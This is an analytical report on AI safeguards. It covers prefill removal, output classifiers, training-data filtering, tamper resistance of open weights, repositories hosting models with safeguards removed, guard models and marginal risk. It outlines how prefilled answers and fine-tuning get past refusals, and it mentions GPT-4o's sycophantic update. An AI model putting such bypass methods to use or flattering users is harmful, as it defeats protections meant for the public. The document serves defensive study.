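| Producing a fixed format | Structured outputs, which make the answer follow a format the developer specifies |
| Sorting items into categories | Structured outputs, or a tool that accepts only the permitted labels |
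| Skipping an introduction | An instruction in the system message, with any leftover introduction removed afterwards |
| Avoiding needless refusals | A clear request in the user's message |
| Continuing an interrupted answer | A new user message that quotes the end of the answer, or a fresh attempt |
| Repeating reminders in a long conversation | Reminders in the user's turn, or information supplied through tools |

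Several of these replacements move the caller's words from the assistant's turn to the user's. The model can still read an interrupted draft there, but it starts its answer from the first token, where refusal training is strongest. This may be slightly worse for a writer, since the model could reword the sentence where the draft broke off.

With structured outputs, a developer specifies that an answer must contain, for example, a name, a date and a price, and the model fills them in. This gives a program the predictable format it needs without letting the caller write the start of the reply. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that organisations using their own encryption keys can't use structured outputs with Fable models and have to rely on instructions instead.

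Prefill had already become less useful with models that reason before they answer. According to a late-2025 version of Anthropic's old guide, it could not be used with extended thinking, Claude's reasoning mode. Several of the newest Claude models always reason. Anthropic has also removed a related way of dictating the form of a reply. According to *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers can no longer force that model to call a tool, though they can still ask it to.

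The change broke some existing software. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), from Agno, which makes software for building agents, reports silent failures and malformed requests in conversations that ended with an assistant message. Agno now adds a user message automatically in such cases. It does this on Amazon's and Google's platforms too, so customers can't restore prefill by using the newer Claude models through another cloud.

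Earlier Claude models still accept prefill. They include Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic's guide lists among its current models.

#### What the removal protects

Removing prefill limits what customers can send, but it doesn't necessarily make the model more resistant. Anthropic's testers kept the feature. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an automated audit in which one model investigates another by playing users, simulating tools and sometimes writing part of the target's answer. Anthropic says that writing part of the answer helps a little in getting the target to describe itself.

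The company tells the model that scores these conversations not to treat behaviour after a partial prefill as an opportunity for real-world misuse, because the public can't prefill responses. This is reasonable for a score meant to reflect risk through the API, but the assumption would be wrong for a model whose weights had leaked, since anyone running a copy could write the opening of any answer.

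Callers can still include complete assistant messages earlier in a conversation. Developers have good reasons to do this, such as restoring a saved chat or showing the model examples of the answers they want. Anthropic's audit separately scores cases where the auditor inserts harmful messages in the model's voice. The system card describes this as less powerful than a partial prefill, probably because the model then starts a new turn and can again refuse from the first token.

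### Why an output classifier can still act

A response prefill works by changing the text from which the model predicts the next token. A separate output classifier instead estimates whether the answer is harmful, and dangerous instructions in the answer are equally dangerous whether the user or the model wrote the opening.

Suppose, for illustration, that a supplied opening leads a model to write a harmful answer half the time, and that a classifier misses 5% of harmful answers. The share of attempts that succeed is:

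P(harmful answer delivered) = P(model writes it) × P(classifier misses it) = 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5%

Training the model to refuse partway through a response would reduce how often it writes a harmful answer. If it did so in only 4% of attempts and output moderation missed 5% of those answers, 0.2% of attempts would succeed. The 5% is close to the miss rate in Anthropic's 2025 tests on weapons questions, but those tests covered other attacks, and a persistent attacker could raise that rate.

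The classifier's input must include the supplied opening as well as the rest of the answer, just as an exchange classifier's input includes the prompt. This is easy in a chat interface because the request shows which words the caller put in the assistant's turn. The provider can check those words before the model runs, then check them together with the generated text as the answer grows.

Providers can both reject prefill and run safety classifiers, as with Claude Fable 5.1. If a caller found another way to influence the start of an answer, the classifiers would still check the rest.

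Software can also check the model's internal activations for signs of harmful content. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) studies the effect of inserting the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The activations at that marker distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones much more clearly than the activations at the answer's last word. The distinction also becomes clearer further into the answer, as the input includes more of the harmful content. A probe that reads these activations could therefore catch a harmful answer even if its opening had already bypassed the model's usual refusal.

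A completion endpoint is harder to moderate than a chat endpoint because the request, the supplied opening and the continuation can arrive as one text with no marked boundaries. A novelist's half-finished crime scene and a disguised request for instructions may look much alike where the text breaks off. A host can still run a classifier over the whole text, including the model's continuation, and stop the output once it becomes dangerous.

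## Safeguards for models with public weights

A company that hosts an open-weight model can run such a classifier, but the model's developer can't make it do so. The developer controls the safeguards only until release. After that they depend on the website that distributes the weights, the company that runs them and the business that builds an application on them. Someone running the model on a private computer can discard most of what these parties add:

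| Stage | Who acts | What they can enforce | What a local user can discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Developer | Leaving dangerous material out of the training text | Nothing directly, though the user can try to supply the missing knowledge |
| Before release | Developer | Refusal training, resistance to alteration, and a delayed or cancelled release | Refusal training and, with more effort, resistance to alteration |
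| Repository | Website that distributes the weights | Removing a model's page or suspending the uploader | Nothing needs discarding, because removal doesn't affect downloaded copies |
| Hosting company | Company that runs the weights | Filters, logs and suspensions for its own customers | All of them, by running the model elsewhere |
| Application | Business that builds on the model | Filters and access limits for its own users | All of them |

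### Filtering the training data

Refusal training discourages a model from giving out dangerous information it has learned. A developer can instead remove documents on a dangerous subject before training, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this approach on biology that could help someone make a weapon.

To sort hundreds of millions of documents, the researchers built a cascade like the ones that moderate live conversations. The first check took little compute. It searched each document for technical terms from a list, which the researchers had used a language model to compile from 24,453 documents on biological threats. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. The rest could go to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 examples to distinguish threat-related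 biology from ordinary biology and other text.

The classifier greatly reduced the number of documents discarded unnecessarily. O'Brien and colleagues finished training on higher-quality and more specialised text, as developers often do. Of every 1,000 documents in this final stage, the list passed about 906 and escalated 94 to the classifier. The classifier removed about 50 of those and kept the other 44, which the list alone would have removed. Running it took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

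The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered data, another only on documents that passed the list filter, and a third with the classifier helping to filter documents in the final stage.

The team tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on facts related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. With four options, guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so the team dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, it scored each possible answer separately so that a model couldn't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test, and the team found no loss of knowledge in unrelated subjects.

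O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much text rather than too little. Losing one document on cell biology probably does little damage, since many others cover the same facts. A dangerous document that gets through could matter more, especially for a large model that learns more from each example. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) treat it as an open question whether larger models need stricter filtering.

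#### What filtering leaves in place

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when the abstract came with the question. An agent that can search the web might therefore recover much of what the filter removed. The team points out that such an agent would add little in these cases, because a person could run the same search.

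The provider of a hosted model could make use of this weakness by training the model without dual-use biology data and letting it consult a database on the subject only when a verified researcher is asking. With public weights, nobody can enforce that restriction, so a vaccine researcher and an attacker could both give the model whatever papers they have.

Filtering training data also seems to prevent models from learning harmful knowledge, but not from behaving harmfully. Researchers had previously removed abusive and otherwise harmful text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that a model needs precise facts to help with a pathogen, which only a few documents contain, but can be abusive using ordinary language. This hypothesis fits both sets of results.

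Filtering is also difficult in computer security, because removing everything about software vulnerabilities would make a model worse at fixing them.

The evidence from other models is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite two studies in which filtering greatly reduced knowledge related to biological risk, but another study found that one version of the method was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering out a whole scientific field works better than filtering out a narrow topic, and that the details of the filter matter. Developers seldom publish those details, so it is hard to tell why one filter worked and another didn't.

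O'Brien and colleagues' models were small, were not trained as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of their size. Multiple-choice questions also can't test whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

The team also tried teaching models false information about biological threats. They had another language model rewrite the 24,453 documents with subtle or obvious errors, then mixed the results into the final stage of training. This added no clear protection, and the models often scored higher on questions about biological threats. The team suspects that the false documents still taught the models enough about the style of biology questions to guess better.

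### Making weights resist alteration

If a model has already learned something dangerous, its developer can try to make that knowledge hard to use and the safeguard hard to remove. One such method, circuit breaking, changes how the model processes dangerous text internally. It compares the activations in the original model, h, with those in the new one, h′:

cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ × ‖h′‖)

This number, the cosine similarity, is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training pushes it towards 0 for dangerous text and keeps h′ close to h for harmless text. The model's later layers then no longer receive the pattern they need to continue a dangerous answer.

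Circuit breaking and data filtering protected about equally well before anyone altered the models. O'Brien and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on biology papers to see how long the protection would last. In the filtered models, it lasted for up to 10,000 training steps (each a small update to the weights) and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as in the models with circuit breaking alone.

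Circuit breaking also wore off quickly when the team trained the models on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, but the same training did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. A hospital that adapts a model to its own documents might therefore weaken such a safeguard by accident. This is probably because safeguards added by later training suppress knowledge that is still in the weights. A filtered model has much less of that knowledge to recover, so an attacker has to teach it the subject from the beginning.

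The two methods cover different weaknesses. Models with circuit breaking could resist using dangerous passages in the prompt, but the filtered models could not. Combining the methods gave the best overall protection, but every model's safeguards failed when the team both retrained it and supplied the relevant text.

So far, people have been able to remove safeguards from public weights at low cost. University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers could alter all 21 leading models they tested to bypass the models' protections.

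Defences described as strongly resistant to alteration have often failed in independent tests. Casper and colleagues report that papers often describe their proposed defences as surviving thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers tested the defences, the best lasted only several hundred training steps. One reason is that each developer prepares a model for a narrow range of alterations, and other people try alterations outside that range. Defences that last longer also tend to reduce the model's knowledge and fluency, which gives users a reason to choose an unprotected model.

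Even 10,000 steps is not much training. O'Brien and colleagues' test took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and they acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting the training material. The research documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to create, and writing truly dangerous instructions would take rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how much of that material an attacker would need, so this obstacle could be larger or smaller than it looks.

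These methods can therefore make misuse slower and more expensive, but can't rule it out. That may still be worthwhile against a novice with little money, but it does much less against a state laboratory with its own experts. Training a model to refuse later in an answer has the same limit, since users can also change the weights that produce those refusals.

### Testing and delaying a release

To decide sensibly whether to publish a model's weights, a developer needs to know how dangerous the model would be after someone altered it, as well as how the finished version behaves. In a tampering evaluation, the developer's own staff remove the safeguards or retrain the model for harm, then measure what it can do.

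Few developers report having done this. Casper and colleagues chose the ten organisations whose open models had the most downloads and checked the documentation for one model family from each, all released in 2025:

| Safeguard | Model families whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Filtering or choosing training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training to resist alteration | 0 of 10 |
| Tampering evaluation | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
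| Staged release | 0 of 10 |
| Methods for tracing copies | 0 of 10 |

These counts measure what developers wrote, so some may have used a safeguard without mentioning it. A mention can also be as short as one sentence, and some of the six described choosing safe examples for later training instead of filtering the original text. Casper and colleagues also note that private companies have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open models. The developer pays for all the work of making a model hard to alter, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

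Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, staged one release in August 2026. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it published the model's scores on two cybersecurity tests but held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. During that time it could still have changed the model or kept it private. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged, when it announced the plan, that it couldn't control how people modified the model after release.

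Two weeks gives defenders a head start, but it is a short time to find every dangerous use of a model. A longer trial through an ordinary API would reveal more, because the developer could watch how real customers used the model before deciding whether to release the weights.

Developers could also release only part of a model. In a split deployment, the user's computer runs some layers and the developer's server runs the others. The developer can then monitor use and cut off access, but the two machines have to communicate for every token, which slows generation. An attacker may also be able to reconstruct the missing layers, especially if there are only a few.

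Another option is to publish the weights in encrypted form and require users to send each input to the developer for matching encryption. Current methods can only handle models with tens of millions of parameters, and the leading open models have thousands of times more. A third option is to lock the model to approved hardware, which few users own. Casper and colleagues see all three as possible steps towards full release but expect the last two to be useful only in special cases.

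### Why a release cannot be undone

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous one. Because the model ran on OpenAI's servers, the reversal reached every user without their having to do anything.

OpenAI couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues compared the two cases. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but every host and user would have to choose to install it. Anyone who likes or benefits from the fault can keep the old files.

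A correction also doesn't spread to models that other people have built from the original. One person may have trained a copy on legal documents, another may have compressed it to fit a laptop, and a third may have merged it with a different model. Each of these models has new weights, so its maker would have to repeat the work with the corrected version, and many makers will have moved on to other projects.

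Deleting a model's original download page doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Suppose a million people have downloaded a model and 99% of them delete it. That leaves 10,000 copies, and any one of them is enough to put the model back online.

This has already happened with image models. In 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing them, banned models designed to imitate real people, after users had made nonconsensual pornography with them. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

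Better tracing might help a repository recognise models like these when someone uploads them again. Researchers can compare two sets of weights and estimate whether one came from the other, but checking an entire site such as Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons. Developers can also hide an identifying mark, or watermark, in the weights, though many watermarks disappear after ordinary changes such as compression or further training.

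Withdrawing a model still has some effect. If the main repositories and hosts stop offering it, it will be inconvenient for most people to get, and a very large model is of little use to someone without a server that can run it. But this depends on many companies acting together, and the people most determined to keep the model are the least likely to cooperate.

### What repositories allow and remove

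A repository such as Hugging Face distributes model files. It can remove a file or suspend the person who uploaded it, but it doesn't see what anyone asks a model they have downloaded.

In July 2026, Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that cites the publication Transformer. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that over 6,000 models had one common tag of this kind in May, up from about 600 in 2024.

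These upload counts don't show how many people use the models or what for. The total is about 0.2% of the 3.27 million public models that Hugging Face had by late November. It includes only models whose uploaders chose to label them, so the true number is probably higher.

#### The content policy

Hugging Face's policy prohibits content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, reproduces this wording in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* and describes such content as subject to immediate action. Another copy in its archive, *Hugging Face Content Policy*, is dated April 2025 and also requires uploaders to take steps beforehand to reduce the risk that a model could generate child sexual exploitation material or material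 that promotes terrorism.

It is unclear how the rule on malicious code applies to a general-purpose model without refusals. Such a model can write malware or poetry on request, and its maker may not have designed it for either. A model advertised for attacks is a much clearer case. Hugging Face could decide either way, since ConductAtlas notes that the company may moderate content outside its listed categories without defined criteria.

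In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had explicitly promoted for offensive cyber operations. Other models from the same uploader stayed up, including one that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Models from other people also stayed up, even though their descriptions mentioned attacks. The company seems to have acted on the uploader's description of that one model, and a less candid description might have kept it online.

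Hugging Face also relies heavily on outsiders to find violations. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that in July 2025 Transformer sent the company links to models for making sexual images of real people, and the company removed only some of them. Anyone can report a model through a menu on its page, but this opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. That makes the process transparent, but it could also discourage victims from reporting and draw attention to the model.

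#### Malicious files and harmful models

Repositories can more easily find malware in a model's files than judge what the model might write. Malware is present at upload, so software can scan for it, whereas the harm from a language model depends on what a user later asks.

Hugging Face works with the security company Protect AI to scan models for malicious code, and users can check the results before downloading, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator. The scans don't catch everything. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an independent researcher scanned every public model on the site in November 2026 and found five that contained altered chat templates and a Windows program for taking over a computer. People had downloaded them 2,428 times before Hugging Face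 disabled them, and one copy was still available through Ollama. Two of the five were labelled "uncensored". People who want a model without safeguards have to get it from someone who has altered one, and they may know nothing about that person.

#### The case for hosting models without safeguards

Supporters argue that many users have good reasons to want a model that never refuses. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, sees obvious risks in releasing these models freely but accepts that they are effective tools for security professionals investigating vulnerabilities. A developer of software for removing safeguards says most demand comes from legitimate research, but he or she has an interest in that conclusion, and the news reports give no figures to support it.

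In July 2026, Hugging Face said it had used a Chinese open model to respond to an autonomous cyberattack because the guardrails on American models had obstructed its defence (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Axios identifies the model as GLM-5.2. The incident is a strong example of why defenders want open weights, but neither report describes the model as having had its safeguards removed. The standard version apparently refused less than the American models did, so the incident doesn't establish that defenders need versions without safeguards.

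Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* argues that openness spreads power and lets many people examine models for possible harm, but acknowledges that it leaves less control over risk. Removing every altered model would also hinder researchers who study how safeguards fail.

Catherine Flick, a professor who works on technology ethics, isn't persuaded that these benefits outweigh the risks, partly because nobody controls a model after its release. The risks also grow as open models improve. Transformer's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* reports that in September 2026, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote a working exploit for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that a version without safeguards complied with every harmful request in a separate test.

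Andrew Arditi, an AI researcher whose work helped explain how models refuse, told Transformer that he felt "a bit torn". He would like an option between models that the developer fully controls and models with almost no limits, so that users could adjust some behaviour without removing every safeguard. A repository could support this by applying different rules to models that discuss security freely and models that answer anything, but it would have to test the models to tell them apart. Casper and colleagues point out that there is no good way yet to test thousands of uploads, and new ones arrive every day.

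Repositories could take simpler steps, such as hiding models advertised for attacks from search results or requiring users to identify themselves before downloading. A determined person could get a copy elsewhere, but these steps would make casual misuse less convenient while still letting researchers access the models.

### What hosting companies filter

A hosting company has much more control than a repository because it processes every request. It can also replace a faulty version for all its customers at once. A customer can avoid a required filter only by running the weights elsewhere.

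Microsoft filters the models it sells through Azure unless it agrees to an exception, while Amazon lets its customers decide whether to pay for a filter. A business can therefore run the same open model with a filter on one cloud and without one on another, and its users may have no way of knowing whether a filter is on.

The best evidence of what happens without a required filter comes from Spaces, a Hugging Face service that lets people run models in a web browser. Each Space runs a program written by its creator. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reviewed nearly 500 Spaces that edit images and found signs of output moderation in 3% and no moderation of prompts or uploaded images in any. Senator Margaret Wood Hassan cited these figures in a letter to Hugging Face's chief executive, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published in July.

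AI Forensics also created its own Spaces to find out what people would ask for. It didn't advertise them as sexual, but 73% of the requests were sexual. More than 80% of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, nearly always a woman. Almost 7% of the sexual requests involved a minor, which is about one in 20 of all requests, so the material that the missing filters could have blocked was not rare.

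These results are for image editing, and the proportions could be very different for text. The review also covered one company's service for demonstrations, not the paid services that businesses use for large open models.

According to the letter, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some creators of image tools, but said it wasn't technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the platform. A single filter would be difficult to add because each Space can run a different program and handle images differently. But the company could require creators to include a filter before a Space becomes public, and could check the most popular Spaces by hand. Hassan asked what review Hugging Face carried out before publication and what each party involved in a Space was responsible for.

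Whenever one company hosts another's model, the developer may assume that the host will add a filter, the host may leave it to the customer, and the customer may believe that the model came with one. On a developer's own service, the same company fills all three roles, so such misunderstandings are less likely.

### Guard models for willing developers

A business that builds an application on an open model can add the missing filter itself. Several developers publish guard models, classifiers that anyone can download and run alongside another model. Besides Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, examples include Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian, NVIDIA's NemoGuard and Google's ShieldGemma.

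A veterinary clinic with a chatbot on its website could run a guard model on its own server. Visitors could not turn the guard off, because they reach the chat model only through the clinic's program. The guard would not restrict someone who downloads the same chat model and runs it at home.

If the clinic runs a guard model locally instead of using a commercial moderation service, its messages don't go to another company, and the filter changes only when the clinic installs a new version. An update to a commercial service could suddenly start blocking questions about animal medicines. Guard models can also be small. François and colleagues list one method that compresses a large guard model to 435 million parameters, about 2% of the size of the smaller gpt-oss model.

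Other open tools handle narrower jobs. Presidio finds personal details such as names and credit card numbers, and can hide them before text reaches the model. Prompt Guard scans documents and web pages for hidden instructions, which matters for agents that read material from untrusted sources.

Developers have to assemble these parts themselves, and many of them don't work together. François and colleagues found duplicated tools and categories that differ between datasets, so a team combining two collections of examples may have to relabel them. A large company can do this extra work, but a volunteer running a small forum may give up and launch without a filter. Developers often add safeguards mainly to protect their reputation, although laws on child abuse material, copyright and AI can also require businesses to check a system's inputs and outputs.

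When François and colleagues surveyed the available filters, most handled only English text in chatbots. A company serving customers in Swahili, or building an agent that edits files, had far fewer to choose from.

Some of the most serious gaps were in child safety. The usual filters compare an image's digital fingerprint with a database of known abuse images. Developers need permission to use these databases, which don't contain newly generated images. Building a better classifier would normally require examples of abuse images, but the law restricts who may possess them and gives little protection to researchers who want to help.

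## What hosted filters achieve when open models are available

If Claude or ChatGPT refuses a request, the user can take it to an open-weight model whose safeguards are weaker or have been removed. The substitution argument against strict filters rests on this. A determined attacker will switch models, while a student who gets a mistaken refusal may give up. If so, filters stop few attackers and mainly burden honest users.

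Some events fit the argument. The platform in the chikungunya case, for example, began sending biology questions to more permissive models after Anthropic banned its accounts. But the argument assumes that the open model is an equal substitute, meaning that it can do the same task at a price the user can pay, on hardware the user can get, and with the skills the user has. How much a filter achieves depends on how often that is true:

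harmful requests prevented = A × d × (1 − s × q)

Here A is the number of harmful requests that the hosted model would fulfil without the filter, d is the share the filter blocks, s is the share of blocked users who switch to an open model, and q is the chance that the open model fulfils the request. Suppose the filter blocks 95 of 100 harmful requests and 80% of the blocked users switch. If the open model succeeds half the time, the filter prevents 57 of the requests. If the open model always succeeds, the filter still prevents 19, because the other 20% of blocked users don't switch.

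Honest users can switch to open models too. When Claude Opus 5.5 blocked the question about clinical metagenomics, the best answers came from open-weight models, so that researcher would have lost little by switching. A nurse whose hospital has approved only one provider can't switch.

### When an open model is an equal substitute

Almost any recent model can write a convincing scam email, so a filter on one of them prevents little. A model's ability matters more for harder tasks. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, scored 32%, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier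 US models by a wide margin*. An attacker who needed a finished exploit would have lost a lot of capability by switching to Kimi K3, though stronger open models have come out since.

The gap can also be wider on long tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched hosted models from four months earlier on the short tasks, but only a model from nearly seven months earlier on the simulated attack. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

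Cost gives little protection. At the developers' list prices, one long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model made less progress, but an attacker could run it about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. Extra attempts help only with tasks the model can sometimes complete.

Hardware is more of an obstacle, because the strongest open models are too large for a home computer. A company that hosts them may filter and log requests, and someone who runs a model privately at home has to accept a weaker one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics processor match the best models within a year.

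Using a hosted open model takes no more skill than using ChatGPT, and its refusals may not be much of a barrier. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that, in Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude's. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's maker, Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open models.

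The user still has to spot wrong answers and carry out the plan. An expert can make up for a weaker model's mistakes more easily than a novice can. Hosted filters are therefore probably most effective against novices attempting something difficult, and least effective against experts who need only moderate help.

### Marginal risk

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights faces a similar comparison. Marginal risk, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues define it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), is the risk that open models add to what people could already do with hosted models, web search or other existing technology:

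marginal risk = risk with the open model − risk without it

A model that repeats an encyclopaedia's facts about a dangerous virus adds almost nothing by this measure, however alarming the facts are.

To estimate marginal risk, Kapoor and colleagues ask researchers to identify the attackers and their methods, and to establish how much harm already occurs and what defences exist. Researchers then need evidence that the open model makes the harm worse. They should consider how easily new defences could counter the added harm, and state their assumptions. Only one of the seven earlier misuse studies the team reviewed did all of this.

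In early 2024, the team judged that open models posed a low marginal risk for finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and the team knew of no evidence that they had successfully used open models for this. It judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models ran on ordinary laptops, let people without editing skills imitate a specific person, and had already harmed victims.

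The judgement about software flaws is now out of date. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report experiments in which GLM-5.3 analysed security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This is strong evidence of what an open model can do, but a full estimate would also need to establish how many criminals are using models this way and what they could have managed without them.

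How much hosted filters achieve depends heavily on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a post-AI baseline that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which one they use. With a post-AI baseline, small increases in risk can add up unnoticed. If each of ten models raises the risk by 5% over the one before, together they raise it by 63%.

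OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other current models before releasing it in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, a version the company trained to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity still performed worse than its hosted model o3. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises such comparisons because the baseline changes as new models are released and there is no outside oversight. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

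Some companies' policies let them weaken the safeguards on their hosted models if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones, on the theory that total risk will barely change. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that a company may misjudge the competitor's model. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, also grow with the number of users, so a second company with weak safeguards adds to them. One poorly protected release could lead several companies to lower their safeguards at once.

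The essay *Marginal risk is BS* calls marginal risk an excuse for building dangerous systems. It gives the example of a virology laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, which wouldn't be acceptable just because other laboratories were careless too. The objection is convincing when a developer uses marginal risk to show that the total danger is tolerable. But a developer still needs to know what a particular release or filter would change, and marginal risk measures that. Kapoor and colleagues themselves say that their framework can't settle a release decision, because it doesn't weigh benefits or account for unforeseen risks.

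### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models take to match a score on a general index after a publicly available hosted model first reaches it. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. On December 3, Kimi was still the best open model, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

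Kimi K3.1 Pro was further behind in cybersecurity. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, almost five months before Kimi's weights became public.

| Measurement | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
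| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Simulated cyberattacks | About 5 months |

Open models are sometimes less far behind in cybersecurity than they are overall. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed by about six months overall but four in cybersecurity. A developer setting a filter for one subject therefore needs a measurement of the gap in that subject.

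The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. Across 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 8–10 months on those with private questions and 4–6 months on those with public ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions or similar ones, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

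### Filters as a delay

A filter can give defenders time to prepare, even if an open model will eventually match the hosted one. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider similar to Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete attacks.

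Finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix. Suppose defenders finish r fixes a month, each fix takes d months to reach users, and the gap between hosted and open models is G months. As long as G is longer than d:

flaws fixed in time = r × (G − d)

If defenders fix 2,000 flaws a month and delivery takes one month, they can protect users from 8,000 flaws in a five-month gap. In a two-month gap, they can protect users from only 2,000. The gap is 60% shorter, but defenders fix 75% fewer flaws in time because delivery still takes a month. With a one-month gap, they would fix none in time.

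Delivering fixes quickly becomes even more important once a capable open model is available, because a published fix can reveal the flaw to attackers. Ament and colleagues use the term "patch gap" for the time between publishing a fix and getting it to users. Software makers can shorten this gap without anyone's agreement on AI policy.

A delay is less useful where defenders can't remove the danger quickly. A browser maker can ship a fix within weeks, but developing and distributing a vaccine can take much longer, and a few months' delay does little to prepare people for romance scams. Defenders also lose some of the time gained if the filter blocks those who haven't been admitted to a verification programme.

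### The debate over open release

Anthropic's case for restricting access rests largely on this head start and on safeguards that only a host can keep running. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells access to hosted models. AISI has no such interest but shares the concern about losing safeguards after release. It also sees benefits in open weights, and some of its safety research depends on them.

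In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others published an open letter defending open-weight models (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). Google and OpenAI soon signed it too, but Anthropic did not (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). By August the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

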